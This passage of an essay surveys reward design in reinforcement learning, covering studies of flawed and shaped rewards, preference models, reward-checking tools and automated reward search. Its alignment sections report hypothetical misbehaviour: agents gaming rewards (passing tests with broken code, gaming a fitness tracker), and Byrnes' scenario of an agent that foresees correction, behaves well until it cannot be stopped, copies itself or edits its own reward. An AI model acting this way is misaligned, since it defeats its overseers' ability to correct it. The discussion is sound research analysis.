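| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN, a variant of DQN | −0.04 |

One reward, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], gave an average total score of about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 but only 13,000 at 0.99. A likely reason is the constant offset of −1 per step, which adds up to −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99.

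The low correlations probably overstate the differences in learnability. Some of the 5,196 rewards were incorrect, and changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best. Noise also pushes the correlations toward zero. One reward, with among the largest gaps between algorithms, first scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, but 30 new runs averaged about 139,000 and 15,000. The learning-rate comparison is cleaner because the learning rate cannot change which policy is best, but its correlation was still only 0.11.

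Some rewards did work well in more than one setting. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and it did at least as well at 0.8 and 0.5 as the rewards that had ranked first there. This reward is the game's score multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05, and doesn't depend on thirst. PPO and A2C both learned best from the unmodified score. But when Booth and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.25, agents trained on the rescaled score reached only about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for the best reward at that setting.

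### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could on the same game. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. The game placed the food and water at random for each new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every placement.

Of the 30 final rewards, 25 were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had failed to encode the task in that layout. Booth and colleagues checked the rewards with value iteration, a planning method that computes the best policy directly, so slow learning cannot explain the failures.

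The usual mistake was to rate how good each state is and ignore how rewards add up. About 83% of participants reasoned this way at some point. One chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] because being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 on most steps, while a trip to the food risks −1 on every step of the way back. The 0.2 bonus in the corridor fails for the same reason.

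Trial and error could have exposed such mistakes, because participants saw the true score after each training run. But only a third of the possible placements use opposite corners, so someone who trained the required minimum of three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing that arrangement. Incomplete training can also hide an error if the agent scores well before it learns a policy that would score badly.

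Nearly all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. Booth and colleagues also retrained each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, and called the final reward overfit if a discarded one beat it by at least 20,000 points with any of the three. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants submitted an overfit reward. One had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

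This measure makes it easy for a participant to count as overfitting. Over 5,000 episodes, 20,000 points is only four steps per episode, and a typical participant had about three discarded rewards, each with three chances to beat the chosen one. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm, so a choice that was simply poor counts as overfitting. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants had overfit.

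The study covers one toy game and one hour of work, so its error rates may not apply to professionals who spend months on a system. The four-number format also ruled out potential-based shaping, which depends on the current and next states. Still, the game was small enough for participants to reason through, and people have more ways to make the same mistakes in real tasks. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learner.

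### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers working on self-driving cars seldom made this separation. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and found that 13 clearly used shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

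They studied ten of the papers in detail, and eight of these used shaping. None of the eight described its shaping separately from the reward for the task itself, or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. One did report that its cars failed to take the best line around the track partly because the reward kept them in the centre.

Nine of the ten rewards could be tested on two simple cases, a drive that ends in a crash halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

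The remaining two passed that test but allowed too much risk. Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for all nine rewards and compared the results with rough estimates of how often human drivers crash. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still have a higher expected return than if it stayed parked. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety is not a fair standard for it.

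A large crash penalty can teach an unskilled learner never to move, so a designer might defend a small one. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the full penalty in the true reward but starting training with a smaller one that rises to the full value as the policy improves. This makes early learning easier, and the learner still finishes training on the true reward.

All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error, though the review cannot show that this caused the flaws. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards were still often poorly formulated and lacked standardisation.

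### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Instead of writing a reward, a designer can infer one from people's choices between pairs of short clips. This requires a model of how people choose. The standard model assumes that they compare the sums of rewards within the clips, R₁ and R₂:

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Knox and colleagues proposed a preference model that replaces each clip's sum of rewards with its sum of optimal advantages. The negative of this sum is the clip's regret, which is the return lost through mistakes in the clip.

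In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, one clip shows two steps toward the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. Each step away adds two steps to the trip, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has none. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems closer to what they would do.

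Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the right optimal policies. Preferences based on summed reward can fail, for example when every clip is a single step long. In a grid world, the regret model also predicted real people's choices better than the summed-reward model and led to policies that matched their preferences more closely.

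The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in tasks they don't know well. It also assumes that they judge the decision and not the luck, so they would not approve of buying a lottery ticket just because it won.

### Using an advantage as a reward

If people judge clips by regret but the training method assumes they judge by summed reward, the "reward" it learns is an estimate of the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a learner trains on this estimate.

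If the advantage is exact, the mistake doesn't change the optimal policy at any discount factor. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the maximum return is 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action achieves it. In the corridor, the advantage is the goal reward shaped by its optimal values, so it acts as a heavily shaped reward.

A learned advantage can be wrong by a constant that cannot be detected from the preferences. The clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant c to every step changes both sums equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In the undiscounted corridor, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. With the constant added, a step forward and a step back earn a total of 2c − 2. If c is greater than 1, the learner can earn more by moving back and forth forever than by finishing.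 If c is negative, every step has a negative reward, which can make the learner end an episode that it should continue.

Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage avoids this problem, because the constant does not change the order of the actions. Designers who want to keep the usual training method can include clips that continue past the end of an episode, with the reward there fixed at zero. This gives the learned values a reference point. In 30 random grid worlds, adding these clips moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

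Knox and colleagues used computer-generated preferences in all these experiments. On 90 small grids, they first shifted the learned advantage so that the best action in every state earned exactly 0. Training on it as a reward then gave the same performance as choosing the action with the highest value. Without the shift, the two methods differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues could predict the better method from whether any loop had a positive total reward and whether the best policy ends the episode. However, they formed this rule by studying the same 90 grids, so a test on new tasks would be more convincing.

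A further experiment compared how fast Q-learning learned from three signals on 100 grids. It was fastest with the exact advantage, followed by the learned advantage and then the true reward. This is good evidence that a reward inferred from preferences can be easier to learn from than the true reward. But the learned advantage came from 100,000 noise-free preferences, which already contained most of the solution, so further reinforcement learning was hardly needed.

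An advantage is also specific to one environment. If the goal moves to the other end of the corridor, the old advantages still lead the learner to the goal's old location, while a reward for reaching the goal remains correct. Knox and colleagues suggest that reward models for chatbots may also be learned advantages, which would explain why training works even though it treats each reply as a separate task.

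### Tools for checking a reward

Designers can check a reward against people's preferences before training on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some example episodes, and the software counts the pairs that the reward puts in the same order (P) and in the opposite order (Q). If there are no ties, the coefficient is

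(P − Q) / (P + Q),

which ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example uses the driving returns of 10, 0 and −50. It adds a risky driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an expected return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the risky driver above staying parked, while most people would probably rank them the other way round. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67.

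Adding potential-based shaping to a reward, or multiplying the reward by a positive constant, does not change the coefficient, provided that the episodes in each pair start from the same state. Like the STARC distances, the coefficient therefore cannot show which of two rewards that differ only in these ways is easier to learn from.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without help, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a plot. The study ranked example episodes by the game's true score, which it also used to evaluate the trained agents, so the preferences were more reliable than a real expert's might be.

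In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a landing simulation, to match an expert's preferences between clips. All participants saw the return of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

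The size of this benefit is very uncertain. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is consistent with one reward working almost every time and the other four almost never working. A low landing rate could also mean that a reward was faithful but hard to learn from. Participants still adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 without it.

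To save this effort, Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models directly on a smoothed version of the coefficient. On three simulated tasks, these models matched or beat models trained with the usual loss. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate rewards inferred from preferences or a written description of the task.

### Rewards written and selected by machines

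Language models can now do the trial and error of writing rewards. In Eureka, a language model writes code for several rewards, reads a summary of the training results and revises the code. Its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning. *EvoNav* (2026) applies a similar method to robot navigation, but screens the candidate rewards with correlation scores before training on them.

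Like a human designer, a system such as Eureka selects rewards that suit the learner it trains. Eureka needs a numerical measure of success, and a flaw in that measure would affect every selection.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) designed rewards for a racing game without such a measure. In each round, a language model wrote ten rewards from an instruction to win races, follow the rules and show good sportsmanship. The system trained agents on five of them, and a vision-language model picked the best agent. A person then commented on that agent's driving before the next round.

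After four rounds, all ten runs produced agents that stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track. Three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy, an agent trained on a reward that experts had refined. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. Human comments therefore seem to have mattered for fidelity, although they all came from one person.

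The system used the trajectory alignment coefficient to decide which five rewards to train on. Ma and colleagues later found that the coefficient needed about 100 preferences to predict the preferred agents clearly better than chance. Each repetition had collected at most 40, so this filter probably helped little.

Selecting rewards by their training results can also favour lucky runs. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for bonuses that help PPO in small grid worlds, without using a language model. The bonuses rewarded the agent for new views and for picking up, dropping and toggling objects. The three best candidates from an adaptive search scored between 0.68 and 0.71 during the search, but only 0.50 to 0.60 with new random seeds. The three best from a random search scored lower during the search but reached 0.62 to 0.63 when retested.

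The bonus chosen from the adaptive search also beat plain PPO on a task that was not part of the search. But it led to a solution in only 4 of 20 runs, while a hand-designed bonus with events specific to that task succeeded in all 20. For language models, *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly leaves open whether the rewards it found would work with another base model or training algorithm.

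Metoyer also retrained agents with the selected bonus after adding a free action that had not existed during the search. The action gave the agent all of the remaining bonus at once. The average success rate over training was 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it, which was worse than PPO with no bonus. Agents could not collect the bonus endlessly, because the total could never exceed 0.64 per episode. The success rate probably fell because taking the action used up the later bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, which had been guiding the agents toward the solution.

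## Whether alignment should choose rewards for fit as well as fidelity

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Much of it relies on rewards, so it matters whether designers should choose them partly for how well a learner can use them. If two rewards describe what people want equally accurately, a designer may as well pick the one that is easier to learn from. Disagreement begins when the reward that is easier to learn from is less accurate.

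### Giving a limited agent a different goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that designers should often give a limited agent a different reward from their own. They distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent learns from. Most research treats the two as one. In the optimal reward problem, the designer searches for the internal reward whose agent collects the most objective reward, regardless of how well that internal reward describes the task.

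They state the claim in terms of six agents:

| | Usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

A designer chooses an agent's reward and its other settings, such as its learning rate and how far ahead it plans. When computation is limited, choosing the best combination of reward and settings cannot do worse than choosing the best settings for the objective reward, because the designer can always keep that reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the best combination often does better, which would recover part of the performance lost relative to the best agent that could be built from the objective reward with unlimited computation. Finding the best settings is usually infeasible, so their experiments keep the settings most designers use and compare the objective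 reward with a reward chosen to suit those settings.

In one experiment, the agent forages on a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The objective reward is 1 per worm eaten. The agent can see a worm only from the same cell, and its model of the world does not include where it has already looked.

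The internal reward adds a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is therefore larger for actions the agent has not taken recently in that state. The search selected weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Limited agent, objective reward | 0.0000086 |
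| Limited agent, tuned reward | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded agent that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 |

With the objective reward, the agent ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far less often than an agent that moves at random. A likely reason is that it keeps going back to where it last ate. Its model still assigns some probability to food being there, but the next worm never appears in that corridor. With the tuned reward, it ate a worm every 13 steps, about 65% of the unbounded agent's rate.

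In another experiment, the agent could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Tuned rewards helped at depths between 0 and 8, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. They made no difference at depth 0, where the agent acts at random, or at depth 8 or more, where it can plan a route to any worm.

This fits the further conjecture that the benefit of changing the reward disappears as the agent's limits do. The paper states the conjecture for agents E and F, but its reason, that an unbounded agent can maximise the objective return directly, applies to C and F. For those two, the conjecture is true almost by definition, since unlimited settings include every possible way of behaving. The conjecture does not indicate how quickly the benefit fades as a real system improves.

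A tuned reward can suit more than one environment. One such reward penalised the agent for entering places that its model predicted badly. In a grid with two cells the agent could not tell apart, this raised its rate from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids those cells. In a second grid, where a fan blew the agent off course, the same reward raised the rate from 0.0335 to 0.0782. However, the agent was the same in both grids, and Booth and colleagues found that rewards often transfer poorly between learners.

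### What the tuned rewards ask for

The tuned foraging reward has a different optimal policy from the objective one. Eating as fast as the unbounded agent does would add only 0.147 × 0.1153 = 0.017 per step, while lengthening a repeated loop from ten different actions to forty adds 0.074 per step in bonuses. An unbounded planner would therefore prioritize variety over food. The limited agent eats well under this reward because it finds worms by wandering.

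The same problem appears in Acrobot, a standard test in which a learner swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. The objective reward is −1 per step. The best internal reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, on a scale where the line is at 0.5. It helped Q-learning at every resolution of the value function except the coarsest. But any height between 0.1 and 0.5 earns a positive reward without ending the episode, so a learner skilled enough to hold the tip there would earn more by never finishing.

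In both cases the reward is safe because the learner is weak. AI developers keep improving their learners, so a reward that was harmless for one system could fail for the next, and they would have to repeat the search for each new system. The beneficial errors that Shang and colleagues found in language-model rewards have the same drawback, since they help only when training starts from a particular policy.

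A defender of tuned rewards could answer that only behaviour matters, so if the agent collects plenty of objective reward, it makes no difference what an ideal planner would do with its internal reward. This answer is fair when tests cover the situations the agent will face and the objective is easy to measure. Sorg and colleagues could count worms over thousands of simulated steps, but there is no comparable count of how well an AI system serves people's interests. The search would have to rely on a substitute measure, and any flaw in that measure would influence which internal reward it selects.

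### Hints that leave the task fixed

A more cautious approach keeps the reward as the definition of the task and treats everything else, such as partial credit, shaping, heavier discounting and demonstrations, as hints. Training uses the hints at first, then gives them less and less weight until only the real reward remains, so the final objective doesn't depend on the learner's weaknesses. Knox and colleagues, for example, suggest a crash penalty that grows during training.

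In the corridor, the flawed bonus of 0.2 makes shuttling back and forth the best policy. If the designer gradually shrinks the bonus, walking to the goal becomes best once the bonus falls below 0.139, and at zero the task is the original one.

Removing a misleading hint corrects the objective, but the learner may not recover. Once a softmax policy has learned to shuttle, it strongly favours the wrong action, so its gradient toward the right one is weak. A designer would therefore want to check for shuttling before phasing the hint out completely.

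A designer can fix some difficulties without giving the learner a hint. Suppose a few rare decisions matter ten thousand times as much as ordinary ones. The designer can show the learner those decisions a hundred times as often and divide their rewards by a hundred. Their total contribution to the objective stays the same, but the range of rewards becomes a hundred times narrower. This makes learning easier with no loss of fidelity, although it can't replace missing examples.

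*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) automates the use of hints. The paper points out that potential-based shaping does not change the average update in methods that update a policy directly from observed returns, and can make the updates noisier.

Their alternative has two levels. At the inner level, an ordinary algorithm trains a policy on a learned blend of the primary reward, which defines the task, and the designer's hint. At the outer level, a second optimiser adjusts the blend so that the trained policy earns as much primary reward as possible. It can reduce the hint's weight to zero if the hint is harmful.

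The outer level also penalises a high discount factor at the inner level. This favours blends that lead to good policies even when the learner looks only a short way ahead, much like the low subjective discounts of Sowerby and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues point out that a dense reward is not enough, since a step penalty gives constant feedback but no direction.

The method is closer to changing the reward than to phasing out a hint, because the blend can stay in place until training ends. Gupta and colleagues also use it to correct faults in the learner. Many policy-gradient algorithms, for example, leave out part of the discounting, which can lead to worse policies. They prove that some combination of reward and discount factor makes such an algorithm produce the correct update. In tests with both helpful and harmful hints, the method consistently led to high-performing policies.

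The scheme depends on a correct primary reward at the outer level. David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed a two-level scheme for future AI agents in which user feedback serves as the primary reward. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes their example of a user who asks for help with fitness. The agent's reward might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's satisfaction would gradually correct the combination.

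Signals such as a fitness tracker's step count are plentiful and easy to learn from. But as Byrnes points out, an agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or improve all the numbers by forcing the user to exercise. User feedback would normally lead to a correction, but Byrnes worries about an agent that plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it.

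### Whether better learners will settle the matter

There is an argument that the learnability of rewards is not an alignment problem. Learning from sparse rewards in a complex world is a capability that any AI will need to carry out long projects, so developers have strong commercial reasons to build it. Once they have, they won't need partial credit or dense signals, and could choose rewards purely for fidelity. For example, they could withhold the reward for a piece of software until it had run without faults for a year.

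Experience so far gives this some support. Normalised targets, better critics and longer returns have all sped up learning without changing the task. Many rewards that looked hard to learn from were hard only for a particular algorithm.

But waiting for results helps only if people can recognise a bad result. Faults in a program usually show up in use, but a mistaken argument that an AI system is safe may keep convincing readers, and a reward for convincing them would favour persuasive mistakes as much as sound reasoning. Waiting is also slow, and checking every outcome loses much of the benefit of automation.

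Capability and alignment may also be harder to separate than the argument assumes. If a coding agent earns reward by passing tests, it can learn to pass them with programs that don't work. Developers would have to fix the reward to get a useful product, so some of the work that makes a system capable would also make its goals easier to specify. This might not extend to failures that customers never notice.

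An agent that learns quickly can also have a badly wrong critic. In the kind of agent that Byrnes considers, the critic is a learned value function that evaluates a plan before the agent carries it out. Training makes that function approximate the reward in familiar situations, but its estimates can differ from the reward in new ones. If the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, the reward arrives too late to correct the evaluation.

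Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because taking it would conflict with values they have already learned, even though it would be rewarding. The refusal is sensible from the person's point of view, but to someone who designed the reward, the learner has stopped following it.

A critic's accuracy matters for safety as well as speed, and a reward whose values carried over correctly to new situations would be useful. Existing studies offer little help in finding one. Kazemnejad and colleagues, for example, measured a critic on partial answers that the policy itself had written, and its errors could be quite different in situations outside training.

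Byrnes also expects trial and error to stop working at some point. Today a developer who sees a boat in a racing game spinning in circles for points can stop it, change the reward and train again. A sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goal could foresee this and behave well until nobody could stop it. Most people who design rewards work by trial and error, so they would lose their main way of finding mistakes.

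### Judging a reward by what it reinforces

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is usually wrong to think of systems trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO as aiming at their reward, although fidelity and learnability both suggest that they will. The reward only determines how training changes the network, by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. The finished policy need not represent the reward or value it.

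In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press triggers a training update that strengthens the robot's habits of recognising trash and carrying it away. If the robot later discovers that the button causes these updates, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never strengthened an interest in the button.

Turner argues that training selects as strongly for anything that always goes with reward as it does for seeking reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training should favour policies that seek reward, because it selects policies that earn a lot of it. If an agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects all score equally well. Convergence proofs don't settle which of these the agent will learn, because they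 assume more exploration than a sensible agent would do, since trying everything would include trying dangerous drugs.

The easiest thing to learn from a reward may therefore not be the intended goal. If the corridor's goal is always at the right end, "keep stepping right" is simpler than "find the goal and go there" and earns as much reward. When the goal moves to the left end, an agent that learned the first rule keeps walking into the right wall. Quick learning under a well-fitted reward gives no evidence about which rule the agent has learned.

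Turner expects an interest in reward itself to be at most a secondary motive, but says it could grow when training covers many different tasks. Each task strengthens its own narrow habits, while thinking about reward could help with all of them. This exception could be important for language models because developers train them on broad mixtures of tasks. Turner also leaves open how pretraining on text affects the argument.

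On this view, the designer chooses a reward by asking which habits it will build. Reward shaping already uses reward as a teaching tool, and Turner cites it as the clearest exception to the usual practice of treating reward as a statement of preferences. Two correct rewards are then not interchangeable, because they reinforce different steps toward the same result, and a dense reward could leave habits that a sparse one would not.

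Turner's essay raises this question much better than it answers it. Turner relies on reasoning and analogies instead of experiments, describes parts of the model as weakly held, and gives no method for predicting what a reward will build in an agent. A commenter on the essay agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but was sceptical of the particular departures Turner describes, since deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward.

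### When useful steps become goals

Rewarding useful steps is a common way to make a reward easier to learn from. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can go wrong. In the waiting state, an agent can stay where it is or try to reach a stepping stone. On the stepping stone, it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state.

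Suppose an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in 15, each step on the stepping stone gives a reward of −1, and the goal gives 20. A round trip takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, from staying on the stepping stone forever.

Now suppose the training reward is a mixture of 87% true reward and 13% optimal value. The values below are relative to the waiting state.

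| State | True reward | Optimal value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 | 1.31 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

The stepping stone has a high value because the goal is one move away. Under the mixed reward, a round trip averages 1.24 per step, but staying on the stepping stone gives 1.31. The best policy for the mixed reward is therefore the worst policy for the true reward. If the goal's reward is 1,000 and attempts to leave the waiting state succeed one time in 1,000, a mixture with just over 0.2% value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent's opportunities to reach it are rare enough.

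Potential-based shaping could use the same values safely because it rewards changes in value, while the mixed reward adds the value itself on every visit.

Reward learning can produce a mixture of reward and value without anyone intending it. Suppose people compare two clips by adding the rewards within each clip to the value of the state where it ends. The standard method assumes that they count only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and both clips start from the same state, the method learns the value function, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a combination of reward and value.

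Knox and colleagues studied a different case, in which people judge clips by the quality of the decisions. The method then learns the optimal advantage, which preserves the optimal policy if it is exact. So the same method can produce a helpful reward or a ruinous one, depending on whether people judge a clip by its decisions or by where it ends.

A task is vulnerable when the agent can visit the highly rewarded states only rarely and can easily stay in states that have a high value but a below-average reward. Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. In an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ended the game. The learned reward function also rewarded being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

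Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the AI is rewarded for each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, and a cured patient brings no further reward, it may earn the most reward by repeating short exercises forever. The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. But the three-state example disproves the idea that rewarding useful steps will at worst make an agent do the task in a human way.

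### Failing short of the optimum

A reward can also mislead a learner even when its optimal policy solves the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave PPO agents a bonus modelled on biological needs. Each agent has a need to see new views, a need to pick up objects and a need to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slowly and falls when the agent satisfies it. The bonus for each step is the fall in the sum of the squared needs, so the bonuses in an episode cannot total more than the starting sum of 0.75.

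This bonus is close to potential-based shaping. If the potential is the negative of the sum of squares, the bonus equals a shaping reward minus a small penalty for unmet needs. Metoyer then let the agent use an otherwise useless action to reset all its needs to zero.

In a maze where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, PPO solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second maze, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and in none of the 20 with it.

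Good solutions could earn much more reward than failures, so the reward did not favor abandoning the task. A failed episode can earn at most 0.75, but on each of 200 sampled layouts of the first maze, Metoyer found a solution worth at least 1.46 with the reset action available. The best of these solutions used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. The trained policies earned only about 0.69 to 0.72. Metoyer made these checks after the experiments and assumed a planner that sees the whole maze, while the PPO agents saw only part of it.

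The policies remained close to random, and when needs grew slowly they pressed the reset less often than chance, so the agent had not learned to satisfy itself that way. Metoyer concludes only that PPO failed to learn the task. One likely cause is that an untrained agent acting at random resets its needs about every seventh step, which leaves almost no bonus for picking up the key or opening the door.

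The agents with the reset action did worse than agents with no bonus, so losing those bonuses cannot be the whole explanation. In one set of 20 runs, PPO solved the maze 11 times with only the task reward, 20 times with the bonus, and once with the bonus and the reset action. Adding the reset action made the bonus harmful, even though the best policy still solved the task.

A test based on the optimal policy would not have caught this. Even a reward that preserves the order of policies, as Skalse and colleagues recommend, does not ensure that a learner will learn the better ones. To find out whether it will, a designer has to train the actual learner with the actions it will have when deployed.

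PPO solved the maze in 3 of 20 runs when the penalty for each press of the reset was 0.01, and in all 20 when it was raised to 0.1. Metoyer also computed the best policy for a simplified version of the maze, and it reached the goal at every penalty tested. In this case, at least, choosing a reward for fit did not make it less faithful to the task.
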